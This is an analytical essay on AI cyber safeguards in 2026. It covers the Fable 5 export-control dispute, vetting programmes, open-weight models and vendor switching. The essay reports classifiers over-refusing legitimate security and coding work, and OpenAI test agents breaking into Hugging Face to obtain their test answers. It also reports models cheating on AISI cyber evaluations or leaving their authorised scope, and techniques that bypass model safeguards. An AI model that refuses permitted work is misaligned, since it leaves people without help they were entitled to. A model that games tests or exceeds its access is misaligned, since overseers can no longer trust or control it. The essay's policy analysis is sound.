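This is an argument from marginal risk, which counts only the harm that a model adds to what attackers could do without it. If an attacker can get the same answer from GPT-5.5, withdrawing Fable 5 deprives only defenders. OpenAI had reasoned similarly in April, when it questioned how much protection a developer gains by withholding a model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Fable and the State of AI* (2026) gives the argument some independent support, reporting that a company in Prague had matched the few Mythos results that outsiders could verify, using a much smaller and cheaper model with better tools around it.

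Even Haiku 4.5 could write the exploit code, so the code was nearly harmless. But because every model passed the test, the comparison could not show how much more the bypass might have gotten Fable 5 to do on a harder target. Anthropic's claim that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos-class models rests instead on its review of the evidence with the government and Amazon.

The two sides were also comparing different things. Anthropic compared the output of the bypass with what other models could produce, while the government compared the whole model behind the filter with other whole models. Fable 5 stood out by the government's measure, and Anthropic had little basis to dispute this, since it had told customers that Mythos 5 had the strongest cyber capabilities in the world. Anthropic's comparison will seem more relevant to someone who trusts the filter to hold elsewhere,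 and the government's to someone who expects more bypasses after this one.

Marginal risk is also difficult to use as a general rule because it changes as other tools improve. In July, Anthropic proposed a scale that rates the severity of a bypass by what an attacker gains over the tools already available. Its example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A bypass that led a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, before any other tool could, would have counted as serious, but it would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw.

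That is sensible for judging a single incident, but Anthropic set one of Fable 5's limits the same way. Until it had better controls on who was using the model, it planned to block the search for vulnerabilities "that are not easily found by other widely available models". This lets the least cautious developer with a good enough model set the standard for the rest. If OpenAI or a Chinese developer releases a model that finds such vulnerabilities easily, the limit no longer covers them, even though neither Fable 5 nor its safeguards have improved.

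Small steps can also add up. Suppose two developers take turns releasing models, and each lets its new model be 5% more useful to attackers than the best one already available. After ten releases, attackers have a model 63% more useful than the one they started with, even though each developer can truthfully say that its latest release added little.

Anthropic did not apply this reasoning everywhere. It blocked exploit writing on Fable 5 even though other models could do some of it, and it blocked ransomware regardless of what its rivals allowed. A fixed limit leaves defenders without help that attackers can get elsewhere. But if rivals release Mythos-class models with fewer protections, as Anthropic expected within a year, the marginal-risk argument will support far looser filters than those Anthropic defended in June.

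### 26 June to 1 July: the settlement

On 26 June Lutnick allowed Anthropic to resume supplying Mythos 5, the less restricted model, to a list of named organisations and their foreign employees, while Fable 5 stayed under the controls (Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026)). The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Returning the less restricted model first makes sense if officials cared most about who held the models. Also on 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request.

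Lutnick withdrew the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day with a new classifier. Anthropic said the classifier blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model might give some information, but not enough to help an attacker. The Commerce Department's testing centre examined the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found both extraordinarily strong.

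The 99% figure applies to one known technique. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* pointed out that it doesn't show how well the filter would work against a technique nobody has reported yet. The fix is also in tension with Anthropic's defence. If the bypass gave attackers only what they could get from GPT-5.5 or Haiku 4.5, blocking it denied them almost nothing. The clearest benefit of the fix to Anthropic was that it could sell the model again.

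Anthropic also agreed to give the government early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, share information about significant bypasses, and provide staff and computing power for joint research. These commitments may matter more than the classifier. Lutnick's conditions included reporting malicious activity to the government, and he kept the right to reimpose the controls (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

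Anthropic started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners on the severity scale it published in July. A shared scale would have been useful on 12 June, when Anthropic and the government had no common way to rate the bypass. But under the draft, scoring stops if a bypass gives attackers nothing new, which is the position Anthropic had taken in the dispute. Officials who care more about the strength of the model behind the filter may not accept that rule.

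### Who bore the cost

| Group | What it lost | When that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 customers worldwide | The model, though they could still use Opus 4.8 | 1 July |
| US organisations on the government's list | Mythos 5 | From 26 June |
| Glasswing partners outside the US | Mythos 5 | Not with the first US group; on 1 September the newer Mythos 5.1 was still for US organisations only |
| Programmers and security workers using Fable 5 | Requests that the stricter filter sent to Opus 4.8 | Partly on 1 September |

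Defenders abroad waited longest. Anthropic had just extended Glasswing to organisations in more than 15 countries, and it continued to coordinate with the US government over their access after the legal controls had ended. These defenders may have lost less in practice than it appears, because the order did not name the older Mythos Preview, and Anthropic considered Mythos 5 only comparable to it or somewhat stronger. The political effect was larger. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power over the models a "kill switch" and wanted the EU to have its own AI.

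*Disappointment Follows the Relaunch of Claude Fable 5*, published by it-daily, reports that users complained of Fable 5 switching to Opus 4.8 during routine programming work, in one case when someone asked it to look for unused lines of code. People working in C, C++ and Rust seemed to have the most trouble, and words such as "unsafe", an ordinary part of the Rust language, could set off the filter. Many of these reports came from Reddit, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem was, but Anthropic had warned that coding and debugging would suffer.

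Security professionals could not avoid the filter by proving who they were, because the Cyber Verification Program did not yet cover Mythos-class models. Meanwhile, Anthropic's rivals kept selling their products, and the order did not restrict OpenAI's Daybreak. While Fable 5 was offline, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 had the highest score among available models on at least one test of long tasks.

There is no public evidence that the suspension deprived any attacker of anything. Anthropic said on 12 June that nobody had shown it a bypass that led to a harmful result. The government might answer that it acted early to prevent one, and nothing made public since can settle the question.

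### 1 September: the filter loosens

Anthropic relaxed the rules two months later with Fable 5.1, which could look for vulnerabilities in source code. Requests for penetration testing, exploit writing and scanning compiled programs for flaws still went to an Opus model. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* attributes part of the filter's 60% improvement to this policy change. That part did not require a more accurate filter, because the filter no longer had to block requests to find vulnerabilities in source code.

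Anthropic presented the changes as a response to customers' complaints about price, data retention and safeguards. Some of those customers had been looking at other providers. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of the interruptions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026).

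## When the vendor refuses: Hugging Face and the move to open-weight models

A customer repeatedly blocked by one developer's filters can try another developer, or download an open-weight model and run it independently. Hugging Face switched to an open-weight model in July 2026 while investigating a break-in, and people who want looser access have cited the case since.

### The blocked investigation

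Between 9 and 13 July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. They were looking for the answers to their test and gained access to some internal datasets and credentials.

Hugging Face then had to work out what the intruder had done. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 events. The company wanted AI models to read the log, rebuild the timeline, list the credentials involved and separate real damage from decoys. It first tried commercial models. The requests contained large amounts of real attack commands and exploit code, and the providers' safeguards blocked them.

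That account, published on 16 July, did not name the models. According to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026), a longer account on 27 July named them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work". Hugging Face moved the analysis to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which it ran on its own infrastructure.

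Anthropic counts incident response as harmless, so these blocks were probably mistakes by its own standards. But the record of an attack contains a lot of attack code, which a classifier built to detect such code will find, and Hugging Face could not remove the code without losing the evidence.

Vetted access would have helped only partly, at best. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program covered Opus at the time but not Fable 5, and a company that applied during an incident would have had to wait for an answer. OpenAI brought Hugging Face into its own vetted programme only after the break-in (OpenAI, 2026).

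*The safety penalty*, an August article from Cisco's security research group, Talos, says that the switch delayed Hugging Face's response, but neither the article nor Hugging Face's disclosure says by how long. Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July and described the finished switch on 16 July, so the failed attempts probably delayed the response by three days at most, and perhaps only hours. The disclosure doesn't say that the blocks let the agents stay longer or take more.

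Hugging Face's business is hosting open-weight models, so the episode served its commercial interests. That business also made switching to an open-weight model unusually easy, and Cisco Talos doubts that most organisations could do the same at short notice. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safety measures on commercial models. It advised other defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an incident.

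### Complaints from programmers and exploit researchers

Andrew Ng, the AI researcher who co-founded Coursera, had a similar experience soon afterwards with less at stake. Ng's *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (2026) describes a security review of OpenWorker, an open-source agent for office work that Ng had just released with a colleague. The team tried Anthropic's Claude Code, running Fable 5, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.6 Sol. Codex mapped possible lines of attack and then refused to go further. Fable 5's safeguards flagged the scan request. The team finished the review with GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model.

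Ng saw no security benefit in refusing to help people find flaws in their own code. But OpenWorker's code is public, so an attacker could have submitted the same files with the same request. Ng's better argument is that the maintainers should find the flaws before an adversary does. A refusal helps with that only if adversaries have no other model to use, and they had access to the same two open-weight models that Ng's team used.

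Ng reports that the review gave the team confidence in OpenWorker's security. A clean result from a weaker model is weaker evidence that the code is safe, so how much confidence the review justified depends on how capable the models were.

Complaints continued after Anthropic's September change, which let Fable 5.1 look for vulnerabilities in source code and should have dealt with requests like Ng's. In November, techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026) described a senior product engineer who asked Claude Code for easy security improvements to a product the engineer controlled. Claude Code found an oversight that one line of code would fix. The engineer agreed to the fix, but the safeguards stopped Claude Code from making it. The engineer also wanted to know whether published exploits could be adapted to work against the product, which is dual-use work that Anthropic still blocks for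 unvetted users.

The engineer knew about the Cyber Verification Program and objected to its conditions: a wait of several business days, an identity document, the loss of any exemption from data retention, and no guarantee of approval. These conditions are burdensome for someone who only occasionally does security work.

Some professional exploit writers also complained that models behaved inconsistently even after vetting, according to InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект все частіше відмовляється допомогти у питаннях кібербезпеки* (2026), a Ukrainian news report from late July. The same request might get a full answer one day, a partial one the next and a refusal the day after. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the testing firm NCC Group, said that testers can hardly confirm that a flaw is dangerous without trying to reproduce it.

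Paolo Stagno is chief technology officer of Crowdfense, a company that trades in exploits. Stagno's colleagues used commercial models mainly for reverse engineering, and searched for vulnerabilities and wrote exploits on local systems to keep that work secret. A previously unknown vulnerability can be worth hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars, and a leak would let criminals use it before a fix existed. Even a commercial model that never refused would not get this work unless Crowdfense also trusted the developer with the material.

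Chris Thompson, who runs the security company RemoteThreat, thought the developers' policies were pushing law-abiding specialists towards Chinese open-weight models, particularly GLM. These are individual accounts, mostly from people with a business interest in looser rules, and they can't show how many security workers have switched.

### What a user gains and gives up

A user who downloads an open-weight model needs no approval, and the model is likely to refuse few requests. When the nonprofit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, the model refused none of the offensive cyber tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The user can also keep their data in house, which mattered to Hugging Face because its logs referred to stolen credentials. Nobody can withdraw the downloaded model or change its behaviour overnight, whereas vendors that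 build on Google's and Anthropic's models have to expect that this could happen.

An open-weight model may also be cheaper. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 with Claude Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks that both could solve every time. At the developers' advertised prices, GLM-5.2 cost an average of $6.12 per task, compared with $15.17 for Opus.

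Those prices apply when another company runs the model. GLM-5.2 has roughly 744 billion parameters, the numbers that make up the model, according to the security newsletter Resilient Cyber. Stored at one byte each, they would fill about 744 gigabytes of memory, far more than an ordinary computer has. Cisco Talos warns that buying suitable chips can take months and that most security teams have nobody who knows how to run them. A team can rent capacity from a hosting company instead, but the host may apply its own filters on shared servers, and the team again has to send its data outside the organization.

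The user also loses the developer's support and monitoring. If an intruder takes over an employee's account with OpenAI or Anthropic, the developer may notice the change in behaviour. A firm that runs GLM on its own servers has to detect this kind of misuse itself.

Open-weight models can also be unreliable agents. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security lab Irregular in which GLM-5.2's successor carried out multistage attacks but violated its instructions in separate evaluations. Commercial models have this fault too. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, from Ng's newsletter, cites AISI's finding that all five frontier models AISI tested tried to cheat on its cyber evaluations, in 8% to 14% of cases. But OpenAI was able to train GPT-6 Cyber to leave its authorised scope far less often than the previous model. GLM users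 have to do that training themselves or wait for Z.ai to release a better version.

### Work that no developer can see

A developer that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, close accounts, tighten a filter or withdraw the model. AISI points out that releasing the weights gives up these options permanently. The model may still have its trained refusals, but people who have the weights can often remove them.

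How much the public loses when a user leaves a vendor depends on the user. It loses little directly when an honest tester leaves, since the vendor's monitoring would have found nothing to report. The loss is greater if a thief later takes over the tester's set-up, or if the tester's agent accidentally enters someone else's system, because only the tester's own records would show it.

According to Cisco Talos, state-sponsored attackers who had been using commercial models also switched to self-hosted ones after developers banned them. The bans cut the attackers off from the strongest models, but developers could no longer see what they were doing.

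Cisco Talos suggests a gateway that sends everyday work to a commercial model and reroutes refused requests to a smaller local one, which would let defenders keep most of the benefits of both. This helps a security team that can't risk being stuck in an emergency, but an attacker can build the same gateway. It is also bad for the developer, because the requests that disappear from its records are the ones its safeguards found most suspicious.

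### How far behind the open models are

Researchers usually measure the gap in months, by how much earlier a closed model (one available only through its developer) reached the same score as an open-weight one. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, lists several of the group's estimates. Its cybersecurity figure comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka used benchmark scores to calculate the gap in general ability.

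| Date of estimate | Who made it | Ability measured | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | General | About 3 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | General | 4 months |
| July 2026 | AISI | Cyber | 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025 |
| 16 October 2026 | Barry | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| 3 December 2026 | Raschka | General | About 3 months |

The six-month and three-month figures are compatible because they measure lags in different abilities. Epoch AI estimated both kinds of lag and found a longer one for cyber, although it made the two estimates five months apart. Closed models had also improved unusually sharply in cyber skill in April, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, and open-weight developers may have needed longer to catch up.

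The range in AISI's July estimate comes from two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6, which was four months older. In simulated networks, where a model must carry out an attack over many steps, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. One of these networks takes 32 steps to break, and AISI thinks a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI considered the network results weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks.

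Both of those Claude models came out before the April jump, so the July results couldn't show whether open-weight models would make the same jump, but by December one had. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), dated 8 December, the two models performed about equally on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. The weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro came out in November, five months after Mythos 5. AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held since July, while the skill available to anyone who downloads a model had risen. The danger can therefore grow even when the gap stays the same.

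### What a short lead is worth

Anthropic built Project Glasswing on a lead of this kind. In June it expected other developers to have models like Mythos Preview in 6 to 12 months. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that such models "have now arrived". They found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits without human help. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time but failed against Claude models with safeguards on.

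Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it has reason to stress the contrast in safeguards. Barry's estimate suggests that GLM-5.3 may not have fully caught up with Mythos Preview. Six to seven months before August is January or February, and Anthropic didn't announce Mythos Preview until April. Even if the two models were only similar in kind, the head start was shorter than Anthropic had planned.

The head start was also shorter for some defenders than for others. The first Glasswing partners had Mythos Preview for four to five months before GLM-5.3 came out, and the organisations that joined in June had it for two or three. Small firms and independent researchers couldn't apply for a Mythos model until October, when anyone could already download GLM-5.3, though the Mythos model they could apply for was newer and stronger.

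Waiting for access can use up much of the lead a closed model gives defenders. Suppose an open-weight model will match a new closed model in six months. A defender who waits three months for access, as long as GPT-5.6-Cyber took to reach every Daybreak Red customer, and then needs a month to write and distribute a patch has about two months to find flaws. If the open-weight model catches up in four months, the defender has no time to find them.

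The last step, getting the patch to users, has become more dangerous. Open-source projects often publish a fix before they ship the update that contains it, and an attacker can study the fix to learn what was wrong. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, report that GLM-5.3 built exploits this way for six recent releases of Firefox, at a cost of about $1,000 each. A victim would only have needed to load a web page. Defenders who use their lead to find thousands of flaws will publish thousands of fixes, so they also have to shorten the time between publishing a fix and delivering it.

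Restricting Mythos gave defenders time to fix vulnerabilities before GLM-5.3 arrived in August. Glasswing's partners reported more than 10,000 serious ones in the first weeks, and attackers could not use GLM-5.3 to exploit any that were already fixed. Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* therefore went too far when it concluded, by June, that progress in open-weight models had settled the argument over restricting Mythos. But a policy that relies on a lead has to get the model to defenders early, because each month of vetting or staged release shortens the few months they have before open-weight models catch up.

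The case for blocking the public is different, and it weakens as open-weight models catch up. In the earlier vetting example, a filter stopped 9,900 malicious requests and wrongly blocked 49,500 legitimate ones, or five for each malicious request stopped. If an open-weight model could have handled 80% of those malicious requests (another invented number), most of the attackers would use it instead, and the filter would prevent only 1,980 requests, with 25 legitimate requests blocked for each one prevented. The filter would still be useful against the hardest 20%, which only the newest closed models can handle. This favours narrow blocks that developers review every few months over wide ones left in place.

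Whichever of these estimates is right, the lag could change, because it depends on a few companies, most of them Chinese, continuing to give away models that are expensive to build. If they stopped, closed developers would have a longer lead, although nobody could recall the models already downloaded.

### The House chairs' warning about Chinese models

On 20 November the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese open-weight models, citing Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor. According to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026), the chairs called the trend a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They wanted to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

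Running a model locally removes the risk that a company's data ends up in China. But the model may still have learned hidden behaviour in training that the company would struggle to detect. The company can also come to depend on a supplier that answers to another government.

Security workers had been complaining since July that the classifiers kept sending their legitimate work to weaker models. Resilient Cyber described private chat groups full of researchers and security leaders with this problem, and argued that it made a self-hosted model look attractive. David Sacks, the adviser to President Trump, said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones would do, and that "we're only making ourselves less competitive" (quoted in Ng's *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, 2026). A month earlier, Sacks had criticised Anthropic for not fixing a hole in Fable 5's safeguards,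 and the eventual fix blocked more legitimate work.

Refusals probably explain only a small part of what worried the House chairs. None of their three examples is a security company, and the report says that businesses choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good. Resilient Cyber estimates that GLM-5.2 costs roughly a sixth as much as its American rivals. If Anthropic and OpenAI lifted every cyber block, a food delivery company would still have the same reasons to use GLM-5.2.

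The proposed restrictions would, however, seriously hurt the people for whom refusals do matter. If a power company's security team could not use GLM, it would have to rely on vetted access during an incident, with any delays and blocks that involved. An American open-weight model that refused as little as GLM would solve the team's problem, but attackers could download it too.

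## A testing firm and a lone researcher change vendor

A security worker who keeps running into one developer's blocks can apply to another instead of turning to an open-weight model. The new developer then starts its checks from the beginning. Two invented customers show what that involves under OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules for early December 2026. One is a 30-person firm that does penetration tests for clients. The other is an independent researcher who lives on bug bounties, the rewards companies pay outsiders who report flaws in their products.

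### What each developer asks of the firm

The firm does offensive work, so it needs Red Team Access at Anthropic or Daybreak Red at OpenAI.

| | Anthropic, Red Team Access | OpenAI, Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| **Application** | Online, by an administrator | Through an OpenAI account representative |
| **Proof** | Business details and evidence of professional testing, from a published list | Business verification if requested, and details of the firm's skills and planned work |
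| **Security controls** | Phishing-resistant login, company accounts and devices, limits on outgoing network traffic, background checks | Single sign-on; approved network addresses for GPT-6 Cyber by default |
| **Review time** | Target of two weeks, currently longer | None published |
| **Users** | Up to 75, all from the team named in the application | Approved users only; no published number |
| **Data retention** | Required, with an exemption for some customers' internal use | Arranged separately from approval |
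| **Cloud routes** | Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but Amazon Bedrock only with a retention exemption | Amazon Bedrock, with GPT-5.6-Cyber |
| **Client work** | A second approval for each service | Partner programme |

Anthropic lists the proof a testing firm can offer. One item in the firm's own name is enough, such as a recent CVE credit or an accreditation from CREST, an industry body that assesses testing companies. A small firm with neither can instead show a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with offensive security certificates, and a redacted report or client reference from the past 12 months. Meeting these conditions does not guarantee approval, but the firm can see what it lacks before applying.

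OpenAI publishes no comparable list for Red. OpenAI says the firm's administrator has to contact their OpenAI account representative, but a small customer may not have one. Persona, an identity-checking company, may then verify the business before OpenAI checks whether the firm is eligible and suitable.

### The firm moves from OpenAI to Anthropic

The firm's administrator applies for Red Team Access. If the firm qualifies for Defense Access, Anthropic grants that first while it reviews the rest of the application. The target for Defense Access is two days, so the firm's staff could soon use Claude to analyse malware or check reported flaws on the firm's own systems. They would still have to wait for permission to use it for offensive work.

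Red Team approval covers only the firm's own code, products and infrastructure. To test a client's systems, the firm must also register a managed service, in which its own staff operate the model for customers. It must explain how the service runs and what customers receive, and name a company officer who signs off on it. Anthropic aims to decide on the registration in about a week. If the firm registers the service only after getting Red Team Access, the two reviews will take about three weeks in total, even if Anthropic meets its target for each.

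Clients may receive only finished work that the firm's staff have reviewed, and can't prompt the model or see its raw output. This suits an ordinary penetration test, which ends in a written report, but the firm could not let a client's engineers question Claude about a finding. A firm that also sells malware analysis would probably need another approval for that service. Serving customers without approval is grounds for removal from the programme.

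The wait matters little if the firm can keep using OpenAI's models until Anthropic decides, but it matters more if the firm has already lost access to them. Suppose 20 of the 30 employees are testers and the model saves each of them a tenth of their working time (invented numbers). In a three-week gap, or 15 working days, the firm would lose 30 days of testers' time, which is probably more than it would spend on forms and security keys.

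### The firm moves from Anthropic to OpenAI

OpenAI lets vetted users test systems they do not own if they have explicit authorisation, which seems to include a client's server. But its guide for organisations restricts Daybreak to internal security work and excludes "externally offered security services". Together, these rules probably mean that a bank's own testers may examine a supplier's system with the supplier's permission, while a firm that sells tests must join the partner programme.

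The programme would suit the firm's business. In the managed services that OpenAI describes, the partner's trained staff operate the model and customers receive the results, much as under Anthropic's rules. Admission is harder to plan for, because OpenAI does not promise access or a date. In *Become a Daybreak partner*, it invites companies to register interest so that it can assess them for "a future phase" of the programme. OpenAI has admitted specialist testing companies such as NCC Group and SpecterOps, but many of its service partners are large consultancies.

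In the meantime, the firm could apply for ordinary Red access and use it for its own research, such as looking for flaws in software it runs. Its client work would have to stay with Anthropic until OpenAI accepted the firm as a partner. If Anthropic had withdrawn its approval, the firm would have no vetted models from either developer for client work.

### Who keeps the clients' data

The firm's requests may describe a client's weaknesses in detail, so some clients will care who stores those requests. By default, Anthropic keeps requests and answers for its most capable models for at least 30 days. According to Anthropic's *Covered Models*, the company's policies also apply to these models on other companies' clouds, so buying Mythos through a cloud provider does not by itself avoid retention.

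Anthropic has started to relax its data retention requirement. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that it did so after business customers said they could not easily use its best models with sensitive information. The planned replacement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, will let eligible organisations store the data in cloud infrastructure they control. Until that is generally available, some organisations are exempt from retention, but only for internal use. As written, the exemption would cover the testing firm's own code but not its clients' data, which is more sensitive.

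OpenAI can grant zero data retention separately, and generally combines it with Private Safety Processing, which monitors for misuse without keeping customers' requests and answers. The firm could also use Amazon Bedrock, but it would still need OpenAI's approval. HKU SPACE's *Accelerate cyber defense with OpenAI and AWS* (2026), which reproduces Amazon's August announcement, says that Amazon keeps traffic for up to 30 days if its automatic filters flag it, and does not require customers to share data with OpenAI. Customers can ask Amazon for zero retention.

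OpenAI's data terms look better for a testing firm, while Anthropic has the clearer route to client work. A firm with clients who refuse any data retention may have to wait for OpenAI's partner programme or do those clients' work without either developer's vetted models.

### The bug bounty hunter

Individuals can't apply for Daybreak Red or Red Team Access, so the lone researcher can move only between the lower tiers. These permit defensive work, such as checking suspected flaws and analysing malware, but block most offensive work.

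| | Anthropic, Defense Access | OpenAI, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| **Identity** | Government photo ID and possibly a live selfie | Identity check; applicants must be at least 18 |
| **Account** | Paid plan | Eligible paid plan |
| **Login** | At least two proofs of identity; phishing-resistant from 15 December | Two secure sign-in methods, one of them a physical security key |
| **Review time** | Target of two days | None published |
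| **After a refusal** | May reapply after seven days | May retry if the verification process offers it |

A bounty hunter can move to Anthropic fairly easily. Anthropic counts independent bounty research as internal use if the hunter follows the bounty programme's rules, so the hunter doesn't need a second application. But if a company hires the hunter for a private test, that counts as client work. The managed-service form calls for a company officer, so the hunter would probably have to apply as a business.

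A bounty hunter who registers a company could also apply for Red Team Access, which is closed to individuals. The company could qualify through Anthropic's main route with a recent CVE credit in its name. The alternative route for small firms requires two certified testers, so it excludes a person working alone. The company would also need the right kind of account and have to meet the tier's security conditions, and Anthropic might still turn it down.

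Moving to OpenAI takes more preparation. Before OpenAI checks the hunter's identity, the hunter must turn on Advanced Account Security, which disables password login and sign-in codes sent by email or text message. The hunter also needs a physical security key. A passkey stored on a phone does not count, and OpenAI excludes some models of key. If the hunter loses every sign-in method, a saved recovery key will restore the account after a 48-hour wait. Without a recovery key, the hunter may lose the account permanently.

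Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model* points out that organisations also have to ship keys to staff and replace lost ones. A bounty hunter needs only one or two keys, so the delay is a bigger problem than the price. Bounty programmes often pay only the first person to report a flaw, and a rival can report the same one while the hunter is locked out or waiting for approval.

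Neither move helps much if a company wants to see a working exploit before it pays. With either lower tier, the hunter may have to write the exploit by hand or use an open-weight model.

### What the customer has to rebuild

Approval does not transfer even between accounts at the same developer. Anthropic's *You have been approved into the Cyber Verification Program!* (2026), an email of 2 September that its recipient published, gives access to one organisation ID and says that approval will not carry over to a personal or newly created workspace. The approval covers only the uses the applicant described.

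In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user who had held vetted access since April could not turn on Advanced Account Security with a work email address. OpenAI's support staff suggested switching to a personal account, but the user failed the identity check there. Another user reported a similar failure. The posts don't show why either check failed or how common such failures are, but a long-standing customer can't assume that they will pass a second check because they passed the first.

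The customer's record of good conduct also stays with the old developer. If the testing firm has used Daybreak for eight months without a warning, the evidence is in OpenAI's systems. Anthropic's published list of proofs does not include a reference from another AI developer. OpenAI asks for unspecified "trust information", which might include such a reference.

Changing vendor makes the new developer's monitoring less useful at first. OpenAI might notice if an account that normally tested web applications suddenly started attacking power-station equipment. Anthropic would have no history to compare with the firm's first week of work, so a thief who took over the account that week might not stand out.

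Accreditations, certificates and old test reports are easier to reuse, and so are some security measures, such as phishing-resistant single sign-on, which helps with both programmes. The firm would still have to recreate its lists of permitted users and change its software. With OpenAI, its scripts can use an API key, a secret code that gives a program access to the model. Anthropic tells Red Team applicants to replace such keys every seven days, but its set-up instructions say to turn them off. The scripts would instead have to obtain short-lived credentials automatically.

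The firm may also need new permission from its clients. A contract that lets it send a client's data to OpenAI does not necessarily let it send the same data to Anthropic. The client may want to review Anthropic's retention terms before the next test.

Some customers also have a reason to stay even when a rival has a better model, because they hold old permissions they could not get again. The September email unblocked "basic pentesting, red teaming, and bug bounty use cases" on the models then in Anthropic's programme. Existing members kept those terms for those models in October, but new individual applicants get only Defense Access. A bounty hunter approved in September could therefore lose permissions by closing the account and applying again later. So could the few individuals who hold Daybreak Red as an exception.

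### Losing access without changing vendor

Users who stay with OpenAI cannot rely on their existing approval for long. On 1 February 2027, OpenAI will remove gpt-5.5-cyber-preview, the version of GPT-5.5-Cyber that customers use in their own software. It tells the model's remaining users to move to the most capable cyber model available to them. For an organisation, that would normally be GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red approval, but OpenAI said in August that approval for GPT-5.5-Cyber did not include Red. An individual who still uses the old model and has no exception could be left with Blue.

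A tier may also offer less on newer models. Blue users get fewer blocks on GPT-6 Sol, but OpenAI kept its ordinary safeguards on GPT-6.2 Sol for them. Conditions of entry also change. OpenAI gave individuals until 1 September to get a physical security key, then extended the deadline to 1 October. In October, Anthropic aimed to answer applications within seven business days. By December it had a faster target for Defense Access and a slower one for Red Team Access. It had also started accepting applications for some defensive products that customers use themselves, which it would not review in October.

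An individual Blue user who turns off Advanced Account Security, or no longer has a qualifying key, can lose approval and may have to verify their identity again. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

Sometimes the developer is at fault. In August, OpenAI fixed a technical error in its verification process and removed Blue access from the individuals affected. It apologised and told them to reapply under the current rules, with no guarantee of regaining access. At the time, it allowed no appeals or retries after a failed verification. It has since let some people try again, but support staff still cannot overturn a decision or explain the checks behind it.

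Axios observed in June that security companies now compete on access to models as well as on talent, data and infrastructure. A testing firm can therefore lose ground to competitors because of a decision by its AI supplier. Approval from a second supplier reduces that risk, and the firm is better off applying before it needs it.

### Trying the next developer after a refusal

A dishonest applicant can also turn to a second developer. Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's published rules describe any check on whether another developer has refused or expelled an applicant. The two companies may exchange information privately, but applicants could not tell that from the rules.

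If each developer's vetting turns away 90% of malicious applicants and the decisions are independent, an attacker who applies to one developer has a 10% chance of approval. Applying to two raises the chance of at least one approval to 19%, and applying to three raises it to 27%. In practice the decisions aren't independent. A forged passport that fails one check will often fail the next, so the real increase would be smaller. But an attacker can learn from a refusal and prepare better documents.

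Repeated applications to one developer carry a similar risk. Anthropic lets refused applicants try again after seven days, which is fair to an honest person who uploaded the wrong document. If each attempt were independent and had a 10% chance of approval, an attacker would have a 65% chance of being approved at least once in ten attempts. But Anthropic can see the earlier applications and become more suspicious, while a different developer can't see them unless somebody shares them.

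Expelled users are a greater concern than refused applicants. A refusal may mean only that the developer could not confirm someone's identity, whereas an expulsion can follow misuse. If Anthropic expelled a firm for attacking a stranger's server, the firm might still be able to show OpenAI a genuine business registration and a CREST accreditation. OpenAI could use these to confirm that the firm's staff were professional testers, but it would not learn from them what the staff had done with Claude.

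### A shared check or a shared blacklist

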